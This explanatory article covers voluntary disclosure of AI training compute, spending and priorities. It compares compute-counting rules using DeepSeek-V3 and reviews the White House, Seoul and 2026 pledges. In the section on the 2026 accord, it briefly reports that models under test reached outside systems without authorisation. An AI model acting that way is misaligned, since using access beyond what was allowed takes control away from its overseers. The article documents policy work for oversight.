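# Voluntary disclosure of AI training compute, spending and priorities

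## What developers are asked to publish, and what they published before GPT-4

Voluntary disclosure of AI training compute, spending and priorities means that AI developers tell outsiders, without being legally required to, how much computation they use to train a model, how much money they spend, and what they spend it on. Since 2023, governments, academics and some developers have drawn up schemes to encourage it. Before then, pressure to disclose came mostly from within the research community, through calls for better reporting and conference checklists, and papers on large models often gave enough detail for readers to work out the compute.

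### The three kinds of information

A current AI model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by repeatedly running examples through the function and correcting it. **Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates that AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. A neural translation system a few years later took about 7 × 10^21.

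Any such total depends on which work is counted. The final training run is the run or runs that produce the released model. Development compute also includes experiments, discarded versions, the "teacher" models whose outputs the new model learns from, and the generation of training data, so it can be much larger. One project on OpenAI's list trained 12,800 networks in search of a good design, and the estimate covers all of them. Counting only the winning network would give a tiny fraction of that figure. Competing counting rules differ on which of this work to include.

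**Spending** is the money spent on chips, data centres, electricity, staff and rented computing. The cost of even a single training run can be measured in more than one way. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, but said the amortized cost, meaning the share of the purchase price used up by one run, was much lower.

A developer's **priorities** are its stated aims and the share of money, staff and compute it gives to each. The compute share is called compute allocation, which is how the developer divides its capacity among training, experiments, safety work and serving users. Training compute alone is a poor guide to allocation. According to OpenAI, most neural-network computing in 2018 already went to running finished models rather than training them.

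Forecasters want training compute figures because compute is the easiest input to AI progress to measure. New algorithms and better data also matter, but they are hard to track. Governments want the figures so that they can apply compute thresholds, which are rules that cover only models trained with more than a set number of operations. Climate researchers can estimate electricity use from the number of operations, the chip type and the training time. Figures on spending and compute allocation are most useful for checking claims about safety, because a company that calls safety a top priority might give it a third of its compute or a hundredth.

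### Four choices in every scheme

A disclosure scheme has to specify what developers report, to whom, when, and who checks it. Two published designs, for example, differ on nearly all of these points. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, suggested that leading companies send the British government a "training run report". Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, scored companies on what they were willing to make public.

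A disclosure scheme can ask developers for total training compute in FLOP or for the details behind that total. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted both the total number of operations and details of the training time, the number and type of chips, the network connecting them, their location and their provider. Rivals can learn more from these details, but readers can also use them to recompute the total and catch mistakes.

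Anyone can read a public disclosure, while a confidential report goes only to a government, a regulator or a chosen outside body. Mulani and Whittlestone chose confidential reports, which a few trusted officials could read unredacted, because a leak could give a competitor an advantage. For the index, Bommasani and colleagues publish a report on each company after the company approves it.

Mulani and Whittlestone wanted reports before, during and after training, ideally starting a month before the training run, so that officials would have time to prepare. A figure published after release comes too late for that, but it still helps people compare models already on the market.

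The main weakness of both designs is that they do little to verify what companies report. The small government team in the British proposal would analyse the reports for risks and policy implications rather than audit companies' records. For the index, two researchers scored each answer independently and then discussed the scores with the company. This process establishes whether an answer addresses the question, but not whether it is true.

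These choices also conflict. A company will probably share more detail, and sooner, if few people see it, but then few people can notice that a number is wrong.

### How reporting compute became a research habit

In *AI and compute*, published in May 2018, OpenAI estimated the compute used for well-known results from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Growth would have been sevenfold under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every two years. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated a longer doubling time of about six months since the early 2010s, which means compute grew roughly fourfold a year instead of the tenfold implied by OpenAI's estimate.

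OpenAI could draw its chart only because others had published the details it needed. The AlexNet paper, for instance, reports five to six days of training on two graphics chips of a named model. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed 33 per cent rate of use gives an estimate within a tenth of the one obtained by counting the operations in the network's design. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. Some papers lacked the necessary details, and the researchers could not reveal them publicly. OpenAI left out results that gave too little information for an estimate, so the best-known chart of AI's growth covered only developers who had published enough.

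The same post includes an example of why compute can be a poor guide to importance. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer design on which GPT-4 is based, used about 8 × 10^18 FLOP by OpenAI's estimate. This is slightly less than OpenAI's figure for VGG, a 2014 image classifier.

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, turned measurement into a demand. They worried about carbon emissions, and about costs that shut students and poorer institutions out of research: one recent language model, Grover, had cost an estimated $25,000 to train. They wanted papers to report the floating-point operations behind each result, along with a financial "price tag". Their reasoning starts from a simple proportion:

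Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

Here R is a research result, E the computation needed to process one example, D the size of the training dataset, and H the number of tuning experiments. Doubling E, D or H doubles the computation needed to produce R. Researchers often under-reported H. Schwartz and colleagues asked them to report the total computation across all tuning experiments, which makes up a large part of development compute.

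They also explained why the number of operations is a better measure than the alternatives. Carbon emissions depend on the local power grid, and electricity use and running time depend on the hardware. The number of parameters does not depend on either, but two models of equal size can do very different amounts of work. An operation count is based on the model itself and can be compared between laboratories, although it ignores memory use and varies with how well programmers have implemented the model.

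In the same year, *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) made a purely scientific case for reporting compute. It compared two methods of classifying text. With fewer than ten attempts at tuning, the simple method had the higher expected accuracy, but with more attempts the neural network overtook it. A comparison that omits the number of tuning attempts is therefore incomplete. Dodge and colleagues also read 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-research conference, and none reported every item that *Show Your Work* recommends.

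In 2019 NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, required authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reproduces it in full. The last item on the checklist is a description of the computing infrastructure. The 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* from NAACL, a language-research conference, covers infrastructure, average running time or estimated energy use, and the number of parameters. Neither list includes a total in FLOP, though a reader with the infrastructure and the running time could estimate one.

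Authors had to answer the checklist's questions, but Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) told them in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that a "no" was sometimes fine and would not be grounds for rejection.

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four language-research conferences in 2020 and 2021. Compared with the 50 papers from 2018, reporting appeared to rise on eight of ten items, then stayed flat over the year they could observe. The rise is weak evidence that the checklist improved reporting, because the 2018 figures come from reading the papers and the later ones from boxes that authors ticked themselves. Authors' answers are not always reliable. At NeurIPS 2019, reviewers confirmed only 71.5 per cent of authors' claims to have supplied code (Pineau and colleagues). Magnusson and colleagues also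 found that papers with a "yes" on every item were accepted less often than the trend predicted, and they suspected that some of those authors had ticked everything just to get through the form.

Submissions without code give readers the least chance of reconstructing the compute. Only 29.8 per cent of them reported all the efficiency items, and about a fifth reported none.

The checklists could influence only people who wanted a conference to accept their paper, and a company with a product to sell could publish its own report instead.

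### What OpenAI withheld in March 2023

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), still followed the research habit of publishing such details. It gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and plotted performance against training compute. Developers use technical reports to describe how they built a model, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

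OpenAI gave the same brief reason for withholding everything on the list. It did not explain why a total in FLOP alone would help a rival or make the model more dangerous, in the way that a description of the training method might. Outsiders also could not estimate the total by either method OpenAI had used in its own 2018 analysis, because they lacked both the architecture needed to count operations and the details of chips and training time needed for the other calculation.

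The odd thing is that compute runs all through the report. One of OpenAI's main technical claims was that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from far smaller models. It fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the model's final loss (its error at predicting text), C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants. The fit drew on models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the forecast for GPT-4 came out accurate. But the charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, which OpenAI set to 1. A reader comes away with good evidence that compute predicts at least this measure of performance, which is the forecasters' whole reason for wanting the number, and no way to place GPT-4 on an absolute scale.

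OpenAI still planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It had moved from disclosing details publicly to reporting them confidentially to recipients it chose.

Mulani and Whittlestone treated GPT-4 as a break with earlier practice and expected secrecy to grow as models became more capable. They also saw an opportunity in a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told an interviewer that he wanted government to have "much more insight into what companies like ours are doing".

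### The Western-led frameworks

Developers made the first voluntary pledges to a government within months of GPT-4's release. Here, "Western-led frameworks" means five arrangements that followed. The label refers to who set them up, though companies from elsewhere have joined some.

- **The White House commitments:** pledges on managing AI risks that companies made to the US government in July 2023, with a second group of companies following in September.
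- **The Frontier Model Forum:** an industry body for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day; Bommasani and colleagues record that Amazon and Meta had joined its founders by May 2024.
- **The G7 code and its OECD reports:** a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 governments issued in October 2023, and a questionnaire on it that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, later introduced.
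- **The Seoul commitments:** safety pledges that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.
- **The EU code of practice:** a code for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

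## How to count training compute and cost: rival rules applied to DeepSeek-V3

The companies in these frameworks can publish comparable compute figures only if they count the same operations, and they have not agreed on a common rule. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test case. DeepSeek published the model's size, the amount of training data, the type of chip and the hours of chip time, all of which OpenAI had withheld for GPT-4. Developers rarely disclose this much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, found that among the developers of recent reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation.

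### Counting from the architecture

One way to calculate training compute is to work out how many operations the model performs on each piece of training text, then multiply by the amount of text. For most language models a short formula is close enough:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters the model uses, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which predicts the next token, takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to correct each parameter, takes about four more operations.

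With V3, P needs some care. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only a few of its many specialised blocks. DeepSeek gives a total of 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eighteen times too much. The error would have legal consequences in the EU, where the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models and puts extra duties on its developer. The mistaken figure is six times that threshold, although the correct figure for V3 is only a third of it.

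The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* and defines P as the total number of parameters. But the Commission limits the formula to some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, developers can multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For V3, this method again counts only the 37 billion parameters used for each token.

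Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the size of the model. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The short formula leaves out some computation, mainly the comparisons between tokens in a long text, so the figure of 3.3 × 10^24 for V3 is probably somewhat low.

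### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieved.

For V3, DeepSeek reports 2.788 million GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips used for AI training), which gives N times L directly. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. On the 2,048 chips DeepSeek says it used, training would have taken about 57 days.

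H and U are harder to pin down. In one of its examples the Commission takes 989 trillion operations per second as the peak speed of an H100 and assumes 50 per cent utilisation. The H800's handicap lies in communication rather than arithmetic, so the same peak is a fair assumption:

(2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is one and a half times the estimate from the architecture. The two methods would agree if V3's chips had run at about 33 per cent utilisation, which is also the rate OpenAI assumed for AlexNet in 2018. Utilisation that low is plausible for chips with slow connections, which spend more time waiting for data.

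Numerical precision can also distort the estimate. DeepSeek ran much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones, and the chip's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers. Someone who used that peak and kept the 50 per cent assumption would get 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the European threshold. Estimates from the same chip-hours can therefore range from 3.3 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on the peak speed used and the percentage of it that the chips are assumed to reach. DeepSeek knows both figures, but outsiders have to guess them.

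Chip-hours are still worth publishing because they make false claims harder to sustain. If DeepSeek had reported the same model and data but a tenth of the GPU-hours, its chips would have had to run at more than 300 per cent of their 16-bit peak, which is impossible. Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two methods as one possible way to verify a declared total. They also note that a company renting out chips could confirm the hours without seeing anything proprietary. Neither check would reveal a training run that the developer had left out of its report.

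### Where the $5.6 million came from

DeepSeek's famous cost figure is one multiplication:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $5.576 million

The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" splits the GPU hours into 2.664 million for pre-training (the long first stage, on 14.8 trillion tokens), 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant.

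The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the result estimates what the chip time would have cost at that price, not what DeepSeek paid. The Next Platform, a trade publication quoted in TechRadar's *A look at the unbelievable Nvidia GPU that powers DeepSeek's AI*, said "we have no idea if that is actually the prevailing price in China". The total changes in proportion to the price. It would be $2.8 million at $1 an hour and $11.2 million at $4, and no plausible rental price would raise it to hundreds of millions.

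Only changing what is included could do that. DeepSeek said its figure covered the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes wages, since it counts only chip time.

Critics focused on the costs left out of DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. According to heise online's article *DeepSeek*, the company reportedly had access to 60,000 GPUs, including 10,000 H100s that US rules barred from sale to China, and the $5.6 million was probably a small part of the total cost. At DeepSeek's own rate of $2 per GPU-hour, renting 60,000 GPUs would cost about $1 billion a year. But that total covers everything the company might do with them, including building other models and serving users. Working out V3's development cost from it would require knowing how DeepSeek allocated its compute, which nobody outside the company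 knows.

Both numbers could be right, because a company with 60,000 chips can use 2,048 of them for 57 days on one training run. In early 2025, many readers mistook the cost of that run for the cost of becoming able to do it. The low figure reflected efficiency as well as the choice of what to count. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes V3 as extremely good for the compute used, compared with its peers.

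The confusion returned with R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3's pre-trained base and released in January 2025. In a paper in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek put the cost of R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 H800 GPU-hours at the same $2 an hour. That figure covers only the training that DeepSeek added to the base. V3 had cost nineteen times as much, which brings the total for both to about $5.9 million. A developer without a comparable base would have to pay for one first.

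DeepSeek also changed what it counted. About 101,000 of the 147,000 hours for R1 went into R1-Zero, an earlier model on the way to R1, while the V3 total includes no such predecessor. Even a single developer that published in good detail used two different rules within a year.

### The industry's rule: count what ended up in the model

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had identified the problem in a 2022 article that compared compute with money. Shared accounting principles let investors compare companies' finances, but compute had no accepted standard, and even divisions of the same company sometimes measured it differently. Developers who reported on training usually left out earlier runs. CSET wanted standards bodies to work out the rules with the large companies that already tracked their own compute use, but it did not propose counting rules itself.

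Frontier developers wrote a set through their industry body. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, from May 2024, makes seven recommendations. Three of them concern arithmetic:

- **Precision:** every operation counts the same, whether the chip works with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. V3 gets no discount for its 8-bit training.
- **Recomputation:** developers sometimes discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The repeat calculations do not make the model more capable, so they do not count.
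- **Approximation:** developers may leave out small items as long as the total changes by less than 5 per cent. By GPU-hours, V3's two later training stages made up 4.4 per cent of the whole, so a total for pre-training alone would just pass if DeepSeek took no other shortcuts.

The Forum accepts both methods of calculation. It considers the architecture formula more precise and often preferable, and the hardware method a quick way to identify which models need a closer look. The rule on recomputation is another reason to prefer the architecture formula, because a developer that measures utilisation by how busy its chips are will count repeated calculations unless it subtracts them.

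The remaining recommendations determine which work counts toward a model's total, and they have much larger effects. The Forum leaves out discarded versions and branches because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. If a developer joins several separately trained models and trains the result further, all of their compute counts. But a chat model and a separate safety filter that simply run alongside each other have separate totals.

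The case for leaving out discarded work is partly practical, because research at a large company contributes to many models at once and any division of it among them is somewhat arbitrary. But the Forum's stated reason is weaker than it looks, since a developer that trains ten versions and releases the best has used all ten to find it. Schwartz and colleagues had asked researchers to count this work.

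The Forum would also limit how often developers report. If several variants of one base model each exceeded a threshold, the developer would need to report only the best one in each fixed period, such as six months, and could use its own private tests to choose it. V3 and R1 share a base and came out within weeks of each other, so if both had exceeded a threshold, DeepSeek could have reported on R1 and left out V3. Developers could still choose to report more variants, and the Forum mentions wide deployment as a reason to do so.

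### The Commission's rule: count what improved the model

The European Commission's guidelines give developers a rule for telling whether they have crossed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under their starting principle, which is broader than the Forum's, developers should count toward this threshold all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

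The main practical difference concerns synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model. If the data are not publicly accessible, the developer has to count the compute used to generate them, including any examples it discards. A developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it had to generate them all to select those 10. If the developer averages the parameters of two versions of a model, it counts the compute used to train both.

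The European Commission then lists what developers may leave out, and its exclusions are similar to the Forum's. Developers may leave out recomputation. They may also exclude evaluations and attempts to make the model misbehave, because these diagnose a model without improving it. Research that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans" is also exempt, which covers most exploratory work.

The 90 rejected examples count if the developer trains on the other 10, but if the attempt fails and the developer discards everything, none of it counts. The principle is consistent, because a discarded attempt affects the model only through what the researchers learned from it. The boundary is awkward in practice, though, because the developer decides where one attempt ends and the next begins.

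Developers may use either method of calculation, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report, and they should document their assumptions. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to estimate before training has finished. For V3, an estimate based on a guess of 50 per cent utilisation would fall outside the margin. It would give 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which allows for a true value as low as 3.5 × 10^24, while the calculation from the model's architecture gives 3.3 × 10^24.

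The choice of counting rule may no longer matter legally for the largest models, because a model ten times over the 10^25 FLOP threshold exceeds it by any method. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. The choice of rule still affects comparisons between published figures, and it can decide the legal status of a smaller model that learned from a larger one.

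### The wide rule: count everything upstream

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that this takes compute to train the teacher, generate its outputs and train the student, but that policies typically count only the student's training. In an early example, DistilBERT, a small model by today's standards, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that distillation could reduce training compute by a factor of up to roughly ten, assuming students can be about a tenth of their teachers' size. By that estimate, a company with a teacher just over a compute threshold could sell a student of similar ability that was far below it.

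*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles designed to close this sort of gap. They apply to money as well as compute, and start from the compute used "upstream of the final AI system", including compute used for teacher models and discarded work. Developers would submit itemised reports that someone else could audit.

Casper and colleagues record that the Commission's draft guidance also counted the training of teacher models, but the final guidelines exclude it. A European developer therefore counts the compute a teacher used to generate the private examples, but not the far larger amount used to train the teacher.

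Casper and colleagues exempt work done only to reduce risks to society. Without this exemption, a company close to a threshold could stay below it by doing less safety work. The Commission similarly exempts testing but not safety training. It says any compute that directly changes the model's parameters should count, and training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons changes them.

The word "only" makes the exception hard to apply, because developers often use the same training to make a model more helpful and less dangerous. A company that wanted a lower total would have a reason to describe this ambiguous training as safety work. But such training is usually a small part of the total. V3's entire post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, so even a broad definition of safety would barely have changed its total.

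Counting teachers' compute raises more serious problems. The wide rule works well for showing how much compute is behind a single product, but if one teacher has five students, its compute appears in five totals, and adding them up overstates how much the company used. A developer that trains on answers from a rival's closed model also usually can't know how much compute went into that model.

### One invented project under three rules

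Suppose a company builds a mid-sized model with the help of a large teacher model that it trained but never released. **The quantities in this example are invented.** They are in units of 10^24 FLOP and exclude recomputation. The example leaves the teacher and its outputs out of the Forum's total because the Forum's brief treats separately trained models as separate, though it has no explicit rule on teachers.

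| Work (invented figures) | Compute | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run, apart from safety training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Training done only to prevent dangerous uses | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discarded versions and failed experiments | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Training the teacher | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
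| Generating private examples with the teacher | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **16.8** | **3.1** | **3.7** | **16.6** |

The widest count is more than five times the narrowest. It is also the only one above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so whether this model crossed that threshold would depend on the rule used. At V3's ratio of about $1.7 million per 10^24 FLOP, the company could say its model cost $5.3 million or $28 million and support either figure with a published rule.

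Most of the gap comes from the teacher. If the company had trained the model without one, the Forum's total would still be 3.1, and Casper and colleagues' total would drop to 6.0, about twice the Forum's. The industry's rule and the wide rule therefore differ most for small models distilled from large ones. Epoch AI reports that developers are releasing more and more of these, and describes distillation as increasingly standard practice at frontier companies.

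### What an itemised report would add for V3

Nobody outside DeepSeek can complete this table for V3, because the size of the discarded work is unknown. The top line, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is public.

The teacher is a stranger case, because V3 and R1 each contributed to the other. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's pre-trained base, and says it used an internal R1-series model to write reasoning examples for V3's post-training. DeepSeek's account of the stages does not support the idea that V3 was cheap because it copied R1, since more than 99 per cent of V3's GPU-hours were used before post-training began.

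Under the Forum's rules, this teacher would add nothing to V3's total. The Commission would add the compute used to generate the examples if DeepSeek kept them private. Casper and colleagues would add the teacher's own training, for which DeepSeek gave no figure. If that training took about as long as the published R1 training and started from the same base, it would add around 5 per cent, with the base counted only once. A teacher with a different base could add much more. A shared base is more likely, though, and in that case omitting V3's experiments probably affects the total more than omitting the teacher.

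The choice between the rules would matter less if developers itemised their reports. If a developer published the six lines of the table separately, readers could work out all three totals, and other companies could not gain an advantage by picking the most flattering one. But rivals would also learn how much the developer spends on experiments and whether it relies on a teacher model, which they could not tell from a single total.

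Many large companies could build on existing tools to produce such a breakdown. CSET noted that these companies had already built internal tools to log compute use by project, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave their cloud customers tools to track their own use.

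## Pledges to governments and the proposed training run report

AI companies have made a series of public pledges to governments since 2023. The three main ones cover testing, security and oversight. None requires companies to disclose their total compute, a breakdown of it, or the number of operations or cost of a training run. Where companies agreed to prioritise something, they did not specify how much money, staff or compute they would give it.

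| Pledge | Companies that signed | What they agreed to report | Compute or spending figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. July 2024: Apple | Capabilities, limitations and safety tests of significant new models, to the public | None |
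| Seoul commitments | May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI | How they carry out their safety commitments, to the public or, if sensitive, to governments and other trusted bodies | None specified |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Results of internal and external checks, to a committee of the company's own board | None |

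### The White House commitments

The White House's 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments* cover eight subjects, from red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses) to watermarks for generated images. The main promise about disclosure is that companies will publish a report on each significant new model, which should cover its safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results. A company could cover all of this without disclosing the size of the training run.

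In three other commitments that concern money or priorities, companies agreed to invest in cybersecurity, to "prioritize research on societal risks", and to support systems that could help with problems such as climate change and early cancer detection. Since nobody set a minimum, a company could assign two researchers to societal risks and say it had kept its word, and outsiders would have no figure to dispute the claim with.

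The White House also changed which models the commitments cover. In its July text, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company well behind GPT-4 could therefore have kept improving its models before any of these promises applied to them. In September, when eight more companies joined, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. Neither text defines "more powerful". The White House could have used training compute, which companies can calculate before training starts, but it would have had to ask them for the figure.

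### What the companies could show for their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the original text. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only material that the companies themselves had released, not leaks or press reports.

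The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 per cent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero there. The paper gives the average for this area as 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. Only the lower figure is possible, because no company met all three security indicators. The five companies that scored above zero had at most two points each, so the average could not exceed 20.8 per cent. The next weakest area, at 34 per cent, was rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

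A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its commitment, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had agreed to publish information about their models, but not about how they kept most of their other commitments, and a full account of security measures would help attackers. Still, at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably have published more without much danger. High scores also need caution. Watermarking and similar labels scored highest, at 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically.

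Companies scored low on two measures directly related to priorities and confidential reporting. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name the team and document that it had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection did so; OpenAI did not earn the point, despite its overall lead. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, based on signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. All 16 companies, however, earned the point for belonging to a forum where they could share information, because all had joined the institute's consortium.

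The study also could not establish whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies advertise these anyway. Wang and colleagues suggested that signatories publish a report six months after making a pledge, listing what they had done on each point. To show whether the pledge had changed behaviour, the report would need to separate new work from work already under way.

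### The exception in the Seoul commitments

The companies that signed in Seoul agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development, including "as appropriate, before and during training". They also agreed to keep investing in their ability to manage those risks and to assign sufficient resources to the work. Neither these commitments nor the White House commitments specify how much would be sufficient.

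A separate clause covers what companies publish. As quoted in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025), it commits them to "provide public transparency" on how they carry out their other commitments, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information". The exception applies only where the harm would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies should still give more detailed information to "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

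As written, this is stricter than an ordinary exemption for trade secrets, because the company has to compare the damage to itself with the benefit to everyone else. But the company makes that comparison itself, and the clause gives nobody the power to overrule it. The words "as appropriate" leave similar discretion over what governments receive. When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in 2023, it cited competition and safety, the same two grounds that the exception allows. A developer could give that explanation today and claim to be complying with the Seoul commitments.

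Under the clause, however, a company that wants to withhold a single FLOP total would have to argue that a rival could do real damage with it, and that this damage would outweigh the figure's usefulness to forecasters and governments. That argument is easier to make for details such as chip locations or the composition of the training data.

### The 2026 accord and what followed

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. The accord followed several incidents in which models under test reached outside systems without authorisation.

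The accord fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its operative parts. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, both during training and in use. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator would each check that the monitoring works and report to a committee of the company's board. None of these measures includes compute or spending figures. The auditors could presumably ask for compute records, but the public would not see them.

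The signatories also have considerable freedom in how they comply. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they have no common auditor or testing method, though they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the White House had announced no means of enforcing the commitments, which Trump described as "morally binding".

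The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful. It argues that because the companies made their promises in public, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish those that break them. This would work best for promises that someone can test. The agency could easily find out whether a company had hired an auditor, but would have more trouble proving that its controls were not "robust". The agency could also easily enforce a pledge to publish a compute total by a certain date, but none of the companies has made one in these agreements.

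According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October, who were to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) places the group's first meeting at the end of October and describes its task as considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

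Officials then met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it would have minimum internal standards, and would "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 White House commitments, which had none, but they concern safety controls and include no disclosure of resources.

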